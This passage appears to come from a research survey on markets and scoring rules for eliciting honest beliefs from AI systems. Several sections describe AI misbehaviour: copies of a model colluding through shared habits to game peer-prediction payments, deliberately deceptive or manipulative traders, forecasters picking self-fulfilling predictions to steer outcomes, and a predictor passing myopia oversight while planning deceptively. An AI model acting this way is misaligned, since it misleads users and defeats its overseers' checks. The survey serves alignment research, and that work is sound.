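One of these two programs must exist for the twin prime conjecture. If there are infinitely many pairs, a program that searches upwards from n will always find one. If there is a last pair, a program that names its larger number will always win as falsifier, even if nobody knows which number that is. The theorem therefore implies that the price would converge to the truth. The same applies to every claim that for each n there is a p with some property a computer can check.

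This is too strong to be right, because the prices are computable and a standard result in computability theory shows that no program's guesses can converge to the truth on every claim of this form. The mistake probably lies in the rule that lets players pass indefinitely. If the falsifier never names a number, the verifier never gets paid, so even a perfect verifier may not earn the unlimited profit that the proof assumes.

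A deadline for each move would ensure that somebody gets paid, but it would change what the price measures. The falsifier could name a number so large that nobody could find a pair above it in time, and win even if the conjecture were true. The forum version of the proposal, *betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable*, accepts that difficulty can lower the price and interprets the price as the probability that "we will construct" a winning move. The 2024 paper suggests a separate market in game-playing programs, so that traders could add the cost of a program back to the probability estimate.

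Some claims are true although no program can always win as verifier. One such claim is that every computer program has a number of steps by which it has either stopped or will never stop. In the game, the falsifier names a program and the verifier names a number of steps. The falsifier wins if it can name a later step at which the program stops. A verifier that always won could tell which programs eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. But no falsifier always wins, because a large enough number of steps defeats any choice of programs. The theorem does not determine the price of such a claim.

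The game also can't settle a claim such as "Bob committed the crime" if no future observation will reveal the answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that people care about such claims because they are correlated with claims that can have consequences, such as whether investigators will find evidence against Bob or whether office supplies will go missing if someone hires him. They leave open how a market could choose which of these claims to trade and how to settle bets on them.

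### An endless supply of settled claims

The guarantees of logical induction depend on traders being able to exploit the same kind of mistake repeatedly. If the market underprices one theorem by 10 cents and a trader buys one share, she makes 10 cents. The logical induction criterion allows this because it rules out only mistakes that let a trader's profits grow without limit. For prices to become accurate before proofs arrive, the market needs an endless supply of related claims that the theorem prover eventually proves or refutes.

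Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run on each new input, and no proof covers all inputs. Running the program on any single input proves the claim for that input. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of a $1 share in the claim about input n approaches $1 as n increases, however long the proof takes. If these prices kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

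An undecidable sentence A can never be proved, so a trader can't correct its price by waiting for a proof. Settled claims can still affect its price through theorems that connect them to A. If someone proves that another sentence B implies A, the limit of A's price can't be lower than the limit of B's price.

The outcomes of earlier claims also have to be available before the market prices later ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average gap between price and truth goes to zero on sequences where an efficient program can work out those outcomes in time. To show what can happen otherwise, they describe blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 claims, and so on, where all the claims in a block depend on whether the same distant digit of π is even. A trader who can't compute the digit should give each claim a probability of 0.5. If the digit for the fourth block turns out to be even, all 1,000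 claims come true together, and the prices look badly biased although they were reasonable.

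## Markets in which the traders are AI systems

A bet on a mathematical claim can be settled once there is a proof, but most questions people would like to ask AI systems will never have one. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose settling bets using evidence that the traders submit. Their main example is a bet on which language model is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer.

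### Settling on submitted evidence

The market works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each may report a probability for every alternative, submit evidence, or do both.
2. Each piece of evidence supports or refutes each alternative. A test question supports a model if the model answers it correctly.
3. The market closes once it holds K pieces of evidence. An alternative's score, θ, is the fraction of them that support it.
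4. A random draw picks the winner. Alternative i wins with probability

e^(θᵢ/τ) / (the sum of e^(θⱼ/τ) over all alternatives j).

This formula is called a softmax, and its temperature τ determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. If model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60, A wins with probability 0.88 when τ is 0.1 and 0.55 when τ is 1.

A trader who changes the winner's probability from q to q′ earns

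β′ ln q′ − β ln q.

This is Hanson's rule, except that the market's scale, β, shrinks to β′ when a trader adds good evidence. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a smaller β means a higher score, and the trader gains by adding evidence even if she leaves the price unchanged. If her evidence lowers β from 1 to 0.9 at a price of 0.5, she earns 0.07 whichever outcome occurs. At a price of 0.95, she would expect to earn only 0.02, so the reward for evidence is largest when the outcome is most uncertain.

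Evidence also affects which alternative wins, so a trader might gain by submitting only part of what she has. The paper proves that if she holds m pieces of evidence, withholding some changes the winning probabilities by at most m/(τK), added up over all the alternatives. With ten pieces out of 100 and τ = 1, this limit is 0.1 in total, or 0.05 for each of two models. The organiser can raise τ until the possible gain from withholding is smaller than any chosen ε, so that full disclosure with an honest probability is within ε of the trader's best choice.

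But a high τ makes the draw close to a coin flip. Even at τ = 1, a model that answers every question correctly beats one that answers none only 73% of the time. If β starts at 1, the paper's formula requires a τ of about 42 to keep the gain from withholding below 0.01 in this example, though the formula covers the worst case and a lower τ may be enough. At a τ of 42, the price can move only between 0.494 and 0.506, and taking it from 0.5 to the top of that range earns 0.012, barely more than the 0.01 limit on the gain from withholding. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues accept that the draw becomes less decisive, and suggest that the organiser can read the answer from the scores instead, which would make the collected evidence more useful than the price.

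The proof assumes a single trader who makes one trade, acquired her evidence for free, and can withhold it but not fabricate it. The organiser also has to know roughly how much evidence the largest trader holds. This is harder when the traders are AI systems, because ten copies of a model with ten pieces of evidence each look like ten small traders. If they all withhold the same kind of question, they can shift the result as much as one trader who holds all 100 pieces.

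The paper proposes using a language model as a judge to keep out false, irrelevant or duplicate evidence. Anyone who thinks the judge has made a mistake can stake money on a challenge, and the judge then reconsiders its decision in light of the objection. The challenger loses the stake if the judge doesn't change its decision.

Suppose model B answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model A answers 70, but the scorer is biased and marks a quarter of B's correct answers as wrong. B's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and at τ = 0.1 its chance of winning falls from 0.73 to 0.27. A trader who knows both that B is better and that the scorer is biased does best by moving B's price to 0.27. Challenges can correct a mistake that the judge recognises once someone points it out, but not a bias that persists after the objection, because a challenger who expects to lose won't risk her stake. The price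 therefore tracks how the scorer will judge the evidence that traders happened to have. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, who report no experiments, call the judge a central point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors.

### How much agreement among models is worth

Most of the market designs in the earlier sections assume that traders have separate information. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. The usual measure is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes give no hint of the other's and 1 if they always err on the same questions. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

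n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.7, ten models count as about 1.37 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that figure above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Three papers measured this. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of a small model on questions about common misconceptions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

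| Models | Study | Error correlation | Number | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | Begin and colleagues | 0.70 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
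| Six frontier and five small models | Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 0.19 | 11 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Questions that are hard for every model explain only about 7% of the panel's overall shortfall against independent voting.

Better models still make correlated errors. The three frontier models in the table were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. According to Kohli, that study covered more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike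 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

The cause of these shared errors is less clear. Begin and colleagues blame preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one family of models, this step raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim trained three different models with a reinforcement-learning method, and the error correlation between them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They doubt that preference optimization alone explains the frontier models' shared errors. Both findings could be true if such training makes each model more repetitive without making different models more alike.

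The effective number describes how much the average of the models' errors varies and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. The panel of 11 has the highest effective number in the table, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

### Agreement without communication

Copies can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose the two testers from the earlier peer prediction example are copies of one model, and each earns 1 if their reports match. Half of all programs are secure, each test is 80% accurate, and honest reports match 68% of the time.

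Suppose both copies report "secure" for every program written in Python, regardless of the test. Their reports on those programs then always match. A lone trader with this habit would match an honest partner only half the time and would do better without it. But an update to the copies' shared parameters gives both of them the habit, so training rewards it. This requires no messages between the copies and no information about each other's existence. The usual proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the case where one trader changes strategy and the others keep theirs.

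The market of Srinivasan and colleagues pays nothing for repetition, but this helps only partly, because the first trader still earns 0.64 if everyone reports 0.99. Honestly reporting the results of three tests that are each 80% accurate would earn the traders an average of 0.41 in total. If training rewards the copies for their combined earnings, always reporting 0.99 therefore earns more than reporting honestly.

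Trading programs can learn to collude against the rest of a market. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites simulations by Dou and colleagues in which traders trained by reinforcement learning did so.

Using different models is the most obvious remedy. In tests by Begin and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models of different families. Giving copies distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making their answers more random lowered it to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Different models are also less likely to pick up the same habit, since an update to one leaves the others unchanged. But the frontier models in the table shared many errors even though they came from three companies.

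Another remedy is to give each copy evidence that the others haven't seen, such as a different document or test. Its report can then add something new, even though the copies reason alike. This doesn't fix the Python habit, in which both copies ignore their evidence.

The organiser could also audit some questions at random, paying for a correct answer instead of a matching one. In the example, honest answers are right 80% of the time, and always answering "secure" is right 50% of the time. If a correct audited answer also pays 1, the organiser has to audit more than 52% of the Python programs before the copies earn more by answering honestly than by always answering "secure". If she can audit only 1%, a correct audited answer has to pay about 106 times as much as a match. Audits also need ground truth, so a model that can tell which questions somebody could check might answer those honestly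 and still answer "secure" to the rest.

### Experiments with AI traders

In the published experiments where language models trade, the researchers either know the answers or will learn them later.

Galanis tested whether models can infer what other traders know from how they trade. Each market had three AI traders and three hidden yes-or-no signals, which together determined the answer. Each trader saw only some of the signals and traded through Hanson's market maker. The first experiment, in January 2026, consisted of 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The median closing price of the correct answer was close to 1 in the two easiest versions and 0.73 in the third. In the hardest, it was 0.5, the price expected if traders had no information.

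In the hardest version, each trader sees the other two traders' signals but not its own, and the claim is true if exactly two signals are "yes". In fact all three are. Perfect reasoners would solve it in one round:

1. The first trader sees two yeses and can't tell whether its own signal is a third, so it sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have set the price at 0. The others learn that it saw at least one yes.
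2. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third trader's signal had been "no", the second trader could have inferred from the first trade that its own was "yes", and it would have known the answer.
3. The third trader concludes that its own signal is "yes". It can see two more, so there are three, and it takes the price to 0.

In April 2026 Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they more often ended near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong. This result matters for self-resolving markets because their proofs assume that traders can infer the evidence behind each report.

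Letting the traders post messages didn't improve prices. In 99% of markets, the traders on average held back information, posting messages much shorter than their private reasoning. Telling them what had happened in earlier markets didn't improve prices either, and it made their messages more deceptive.

Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each to bet on which of two answers was right. The market chose correctly 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. (The paper also gives 67.6% for a market with one malicious trader, and an appendix gives 68.0% for ten honest ones, so one of the labels may be wrong.) The copies may have done poorly partly because they nearly always claimed to be at least 90% confident and followed a simple betting rule that wasn't the most profitable.

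The same experiment compared the market with debate. With nine honest copies and one malicious one, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine malicious copies, debate was right 44.0% of the time and the market 59.6%. A budget limits how far a malicious copy can move the price, but not how persuasive its arguments are.

Other projects use real events and depend on their outcomes to settle the bets. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Arora and Malpani (2026) replay past Kalshi markets in *PredictionMarketBench* to test trading programs, and report that careless trading can lose money to fees and bad bets.

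As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which language models trade on claims without ground truth, or one that settles an AI market on its own reports and then compares the prices with hidden answers. Researchers could run the second experiment with Galanis's markets by paying the traders according to the last price instead of the correct answer, then checking whether the closing prices became less accurate.

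### Peer prediction with language models

The nearest thing to such a test uses peer prediction instead of a market. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

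ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.5, the second answer's author earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict other people's mistakes, while a misleading answer makes the other answers harder to predict. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer.

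One theorem shows that if all the models have the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward. A second theorem assumes a large, varied pool of participants and experts instead of a shared prior, and shows approximate honesty. Neither theorem covers collusion.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. The model they trained recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though this training never used the correct answers. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

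Weak experts also did well at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than a hundred times the expert's size. According to the researchers, a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on what it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers. The pattern also held for a model from the study by Wen and colleagues that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

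The method is less reliable when deception is common. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The researchers had prompted the copies to deceive, so the test doesn't show whether training on the scores would lead copies to collude.

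The choice of expert matters too. The correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing experts on questions with known answers, but choosing an expert this way requires ground truth. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, with values of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An expert chosen on mathematics problems may therefore work poorly on more contested questions, where people most need a method like this.

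Peer prediction also can't correct a mistake that all the participants honestly share. If every copy believes the same misconception, each copy is rewarded for its wrong answer because that answer helps the expert predict the others' wrong answers.

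## Whether a price reveals what the model believes

A market of AI traders can close at the wrong price because the traders' beliefs are wrong, or because they have more accurate beliefs but earn nothing by revealing them. A developer can't tell which from the price alone, so to learn what a model believes, they also need to know what it was rewarded for quoting.

### One model, three quotes

Suppose a model has read a long mathematical proof and is 95% sure that it contains a flaw. The flaw is hard to explain, so the model expects a human judge to settle on a probability of 0.8 after hearing all the arguments. It also expects other traders, who have studied the proof less closely, to move the price of "the proof is flawed" to 0.6. The best price for the model to quote depends on the settlement rule.

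| What settles the bet | Best quote | What the quote measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A later discovery of whether the proof is flawed | 0.95 | The model's own probability |
| The judge's final judgment | 0.80 | Its forecast of the judge |
| The market's closing price | 0.60 | Its forecast of other traders |

If the judge does end at 0.8, a predictor that quotes 0.95 has a loss of 0.64 under the logarithmic rule, compared with 0.50 for one that quotes 0.8. Training therefore pushes the predictor away from its own opinion whenever it expects the judge to disagree. A quote of 0.8 is an honest and correct prediction of what the judge will conclude, but a user may mistake it for the model's own opinion of the proof.

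A developer could work out the model's belief from its quote if she knew how judges respond to sound and flawed proofs. Suppose judges end at 0.82 on average when a proof is flawed and at 0.42 when it is sound. A model that knows this and assigns probability b to a flaw should quote 0.42 + 0.4b, so a quote of 0.8 implies a belief of 0.95. But to measure the two averages, the developer needs similar proofs that she already knows to be sound or flawed, and the averages may differ for harder proofs. If judges end at 0.8 whether or not there is a flaw, the model should quote 0.8 whatever it believes, and nobody can recover its belief from the quote.

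### Honest answers and predicted human answers

Christiano described the same gap for ordinary question answering in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He imagines a model that receives a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People who know what did happen write the training answers. Suppose the model can work out that someone is going to blackmail Alice. Christiano wants training to produce the "intended" model, which works out what will happen and translates it into words, so its answers mention the blackmail when someone asks. He worries that training will instead produce an "instrumental" model, which works out the same events but then predicts what the people writing the answers would say. If the blackmailer has deceived those people, the instrumental model's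 answers conceal the blackmail.

An honest model and a model that predicts human answers give the same answer unless people are mistaken or deceived. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a diamond on a pedestal. If the diamond is still there, both models say so. If it is gone but everything people can observe looks the same, the model that predicts human answers still reports that it is there, while the honest model reports that it isn't.

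With probabilities, the judge has to end, on average, at the model's own probability, not just on the right side. In the proof example, she correctly suspects a flaw, but her 0.8 is still 0.15 below the model's belief.

Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the instrumental model. First, honest answers have a higher loss on questions that people get wrong. Second, the instrumental model may be simpler. In his illustration, the model's picture of the world, which already includes people, takes a trillion bits to describe. Predicting people's answers takes another 1,000 bits, whereas translating the whole picture into ordinary language takes another 10,000.

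Developers could avoid the first problem by training only on questions that people answer reliably, an approach Christiano considers in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Both kinds of model then fit the data, so the outcome depends on how the trained model behaves on questions that people couldn't have answered by themselves. Christiano reports that many of the optimistic machine learning researchers he has talked to expect capable models to generalise honestly, while many alignment researchers are very sceptical.

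Christiano's own proposal gives the model two outputs, an honest answer and a predicted human answer, and requires them to agree on a set of reliable examples. This requirement rules out most possible descriptions of how people use language, which he hoped would save about as many bits as the honest output adds. Developers would then add examples on which people usually err but a more careful process finds the right answer. Christiano thought it unlikely that many of the details would survive. Hubinger worked on them with him, and Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) reports a long list of problems. For instance, one revised version required agreement only on questions that people ought to understand. A model could easily satisfy this by representing people as understanding nothing, which Hubinger considered basically fatal to that version.

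In market making, by contrast, the predictor is meant to predict human answers, and the arguments are meant to improve those answers until they match what an honest model would report. In the blackmail case, an adversary earns a reward for telling the judge about the threat if it knows of the threat and can demonstrate it, so the predictor learns to take the blackmail into account. The price still differs from the model's belief when the model knows something that no argument can convey to the judge. In that case, the predictor has a higher loss if it reports its belief than if it forecasts the judge's mistake, so better training makes the price a worse guide to what the model believes.

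### Forecasts that change what happens

The proof example assumes that the quote doesn't affect the judge. In Hubinger's loop it can, because the adversary reads the quote before choosing an argument. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't influence the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

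One way to restore the assumption is to use a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, trained one by occasionally hiding its answer from everyone and scoring it only on those occasions. Because the hidden answer can't affect the outcome it is scored against, the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies (*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, 2019).

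Armstrong and O'Rorke had their oracle forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would have made 100 without a forecast. If the oracle announces 100, the company makes 70 + 0.6 × 100 = 130, so the forecast is 30 too low even though the oracle hasn't manipulated anyone. The only forecast that would come true is 175, since 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175.

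That error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants warnings that prove false because people acted on them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the reader of a counterfactual forecast is never in the situation it describes, because she has read it. In market making, hiding the quote from the adversary during training also creates a practical problem, because it leaves the adversary without information about which conclusion to attack. Developers could perhaps show it a quote from an older copy of the predictor instead.

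A predictor scored on what happens after people read its forecast may learn to choose forecasts for their effects. Hubinger's post calls such a system a Predict-O-Matic. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a forecast of p withdraw their money in such a way that the probability of a run becomes

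p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. The table gives the expected logarithmic score for these three and for one forecast that doesn't come true.

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.25 |

A forecast of 0.1, which probably saves the bank, gets the same expected score as a forecast of 0.9, which probably destroys it. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence gets the highest expected score by announcing 0.97. This overstates the danger, but it also makes a run more certain, and a more certain outcome is easier to score well on.

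Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches the probabilities that result from making it. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes and a quadratic scoring rule, the average distance between the two was 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule has to make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where accuracy matters little. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This matters for Hubinger's extension to answers in words, where the predictor spreads its probability over a vast number of possible texts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative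 Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the yes-or-no case and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Training can avoid rewarding influence over the outcome if each update treats the last outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 drifts up to 0.9. The forecasts become accurate in both cases, and the forecaster doesn't choose between the two futures because its starting point determines which one occurs. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market also ends up close to a self-fulfilling forecast if each trader has little weight. Copies of one model might not meet this condition, since training can give them all the same habit and make them act like one large trader.

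### Two predictors in competition

Another approach is to ask the predictor for conditional forecasts, one for each action people might take in response. Once the action is given, the forecast can't influence the outcome, but it can still influence which action people take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, in which someone wants to choose the more promising of two plans. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, she chooses A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 0.2 chance, she chooses B, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56 because B's result is easier to predict.

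Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against one another. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. A predictor then gains nothing by steering people towards a predictable plan, because that makes the task easier for both. The decision-maker also uses the more favourable forecast for each plan, so a single predictor can't stop her from choosing plan A by giving it a low forecast. If one predictor falsely reports 0.2 for A while the other honestly reports 0.5, she still chooses A, and the first predictor's expected score is −0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. In a toy environment, training on this objective made forecasts more accurate and improved decisions, and it could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

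The main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Market making could borrow the idea by training two predictors on the same transcripts and rewarding each for coming closer than the other to the final judgment. They couldn't be copies that always update together, because identical quotes both score zero, however wrong they are. Even if the competition removed the incentive to steer the judge, it would still reward the predictors for forecasting her mistakes.

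Heitzig prefers removing the predictor's choice of forecast to removing its influence on the outcome. He imagines a founder who asks an oracle about her start-up's chances, where announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. An oracle that picked one of them would be making a decision about her future, so it should instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. The rule selects the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of the set and acted on it. In simple cases, this is the range between the probability without any answer and the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. If the bank had a 0.3 chance of a run without a forecast, the answer would be 0.1 to 0.3. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists. However, a market has to pay for a single number, and he notes that set-valued forecasts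 are hard to reward with a proper scoring rule.

### Oversight of the predictor

*AI safety via market making* relies on the oversight described earlier to keep the predictor from choosing quotes for their effects. The judge, with the predictor's help, uses transparency tools to check each model for myopia, and her verdict becomes part of that model's loss. A predictor that fails this check has a higher loss even if its forecasts are accurate. Hubinger wants to catch planning across steps as soon as it starts to appear, before the model can become deceptive.

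The proof example shows a weakness in this plan. The predictor forecasts the judge's conclusions, even on questions about itself. Suppose it does plan ahead, and expects that no judge would discover this even after hearing every argument. It then minimizes its loss by predicting that she will find it myopic. It would give this answer even without any intent to deceive, because it was trained to predict her conclusion. The oversight works only if the adversary or the judge's own tools can bring evidence of the planning to her attention.

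Hubinger's argument that per-step myopia is easier to verify than per-episode myopia is more convincing when applied to the adversary than to the predictor. To quote accurate prices, the predictor has to anticipate a series of arguments and the judge's response to them. Because a good forecaster should reason many steps ahead, an overseer who finds the predictor doing so still has to determine whether it also picks its prices to influence those steps.

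Hubinger doesn't claim that training would produce a model that passes. He thought that for most training setups like this one, the simplest model that fits the training data would generally be deceptive, or at least not the intended model. He added that an overseer with transparency tools might steer training away from that result, but that this would still be quite difficult. He presents market making mainly as a good target for training, with the advantage of being compatible with myopia. Being able to check a property more easily is a reason to prefer a scheme, but it is little evidence that the trained model will have the property. A deceptive model could also quote accurately throughout training, so a good training record wouldn't rule out deception.

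### Comparing a quote with other evidence

Comparing forecasts with outcomes would reveal some manipulation. When the bank forecaster announces 0.97, runs follow only 94% of the time, and about 250 such forecasts would be enough to distinguish that gap from chance. Developers could likewise compare a predictor's quotes with the judgments that follow them. But this check would miss a predictor that preferred 0.9 to 0.1 for reasons of its own, because either forecast would come true if announced.

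Quotes on different questions can also contradict one another. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses a proposal in which people express their background knowledge as a huge collection of statements with probabilities, which a model then uses to make predictions. These probabilities have to be consistent. If four rewordings of "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, but adding the unrelated "tomatoes are usually red" lowers it to about 0.8. Hubinger suggests using the predictor in market making as this collection, because the adversary can cite the predictor's quotes on other questions and is rewarded for exposing contradictions. For example, suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't.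 If the predictor confidently recommends both in separate conversations, the adversary can use the contradiction to argue against it. Hubinger concedes that this can't correct an inconsistency spread over too many statements to summarise for a person. Consistency also doesn't show that a forecast of the judge is the model's own opinion, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

To find that opinion, a developer might try to read the model's own probability from its internal states and compare it with the quote. A reading of 0.95 next to a quote of 0.8 would show that the model was forecasting the judge. However, Christiano's problem returns if the method learns to read beliefs from examples labelled by people. A model that predicts people well represents both what is true and what people would say, and either one fits the labels when people are right. The Alignment Research Center mentions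 favouring readings that vary more as a possible remedy, because a forecast of human answers stays the same when the diamond disappears unnoticed. A convincing test of any method needs cases where people are wrong and the developers know it. In the proof example, developers could plant flaws that judges reliably miss and check whether the flaws change the reading.
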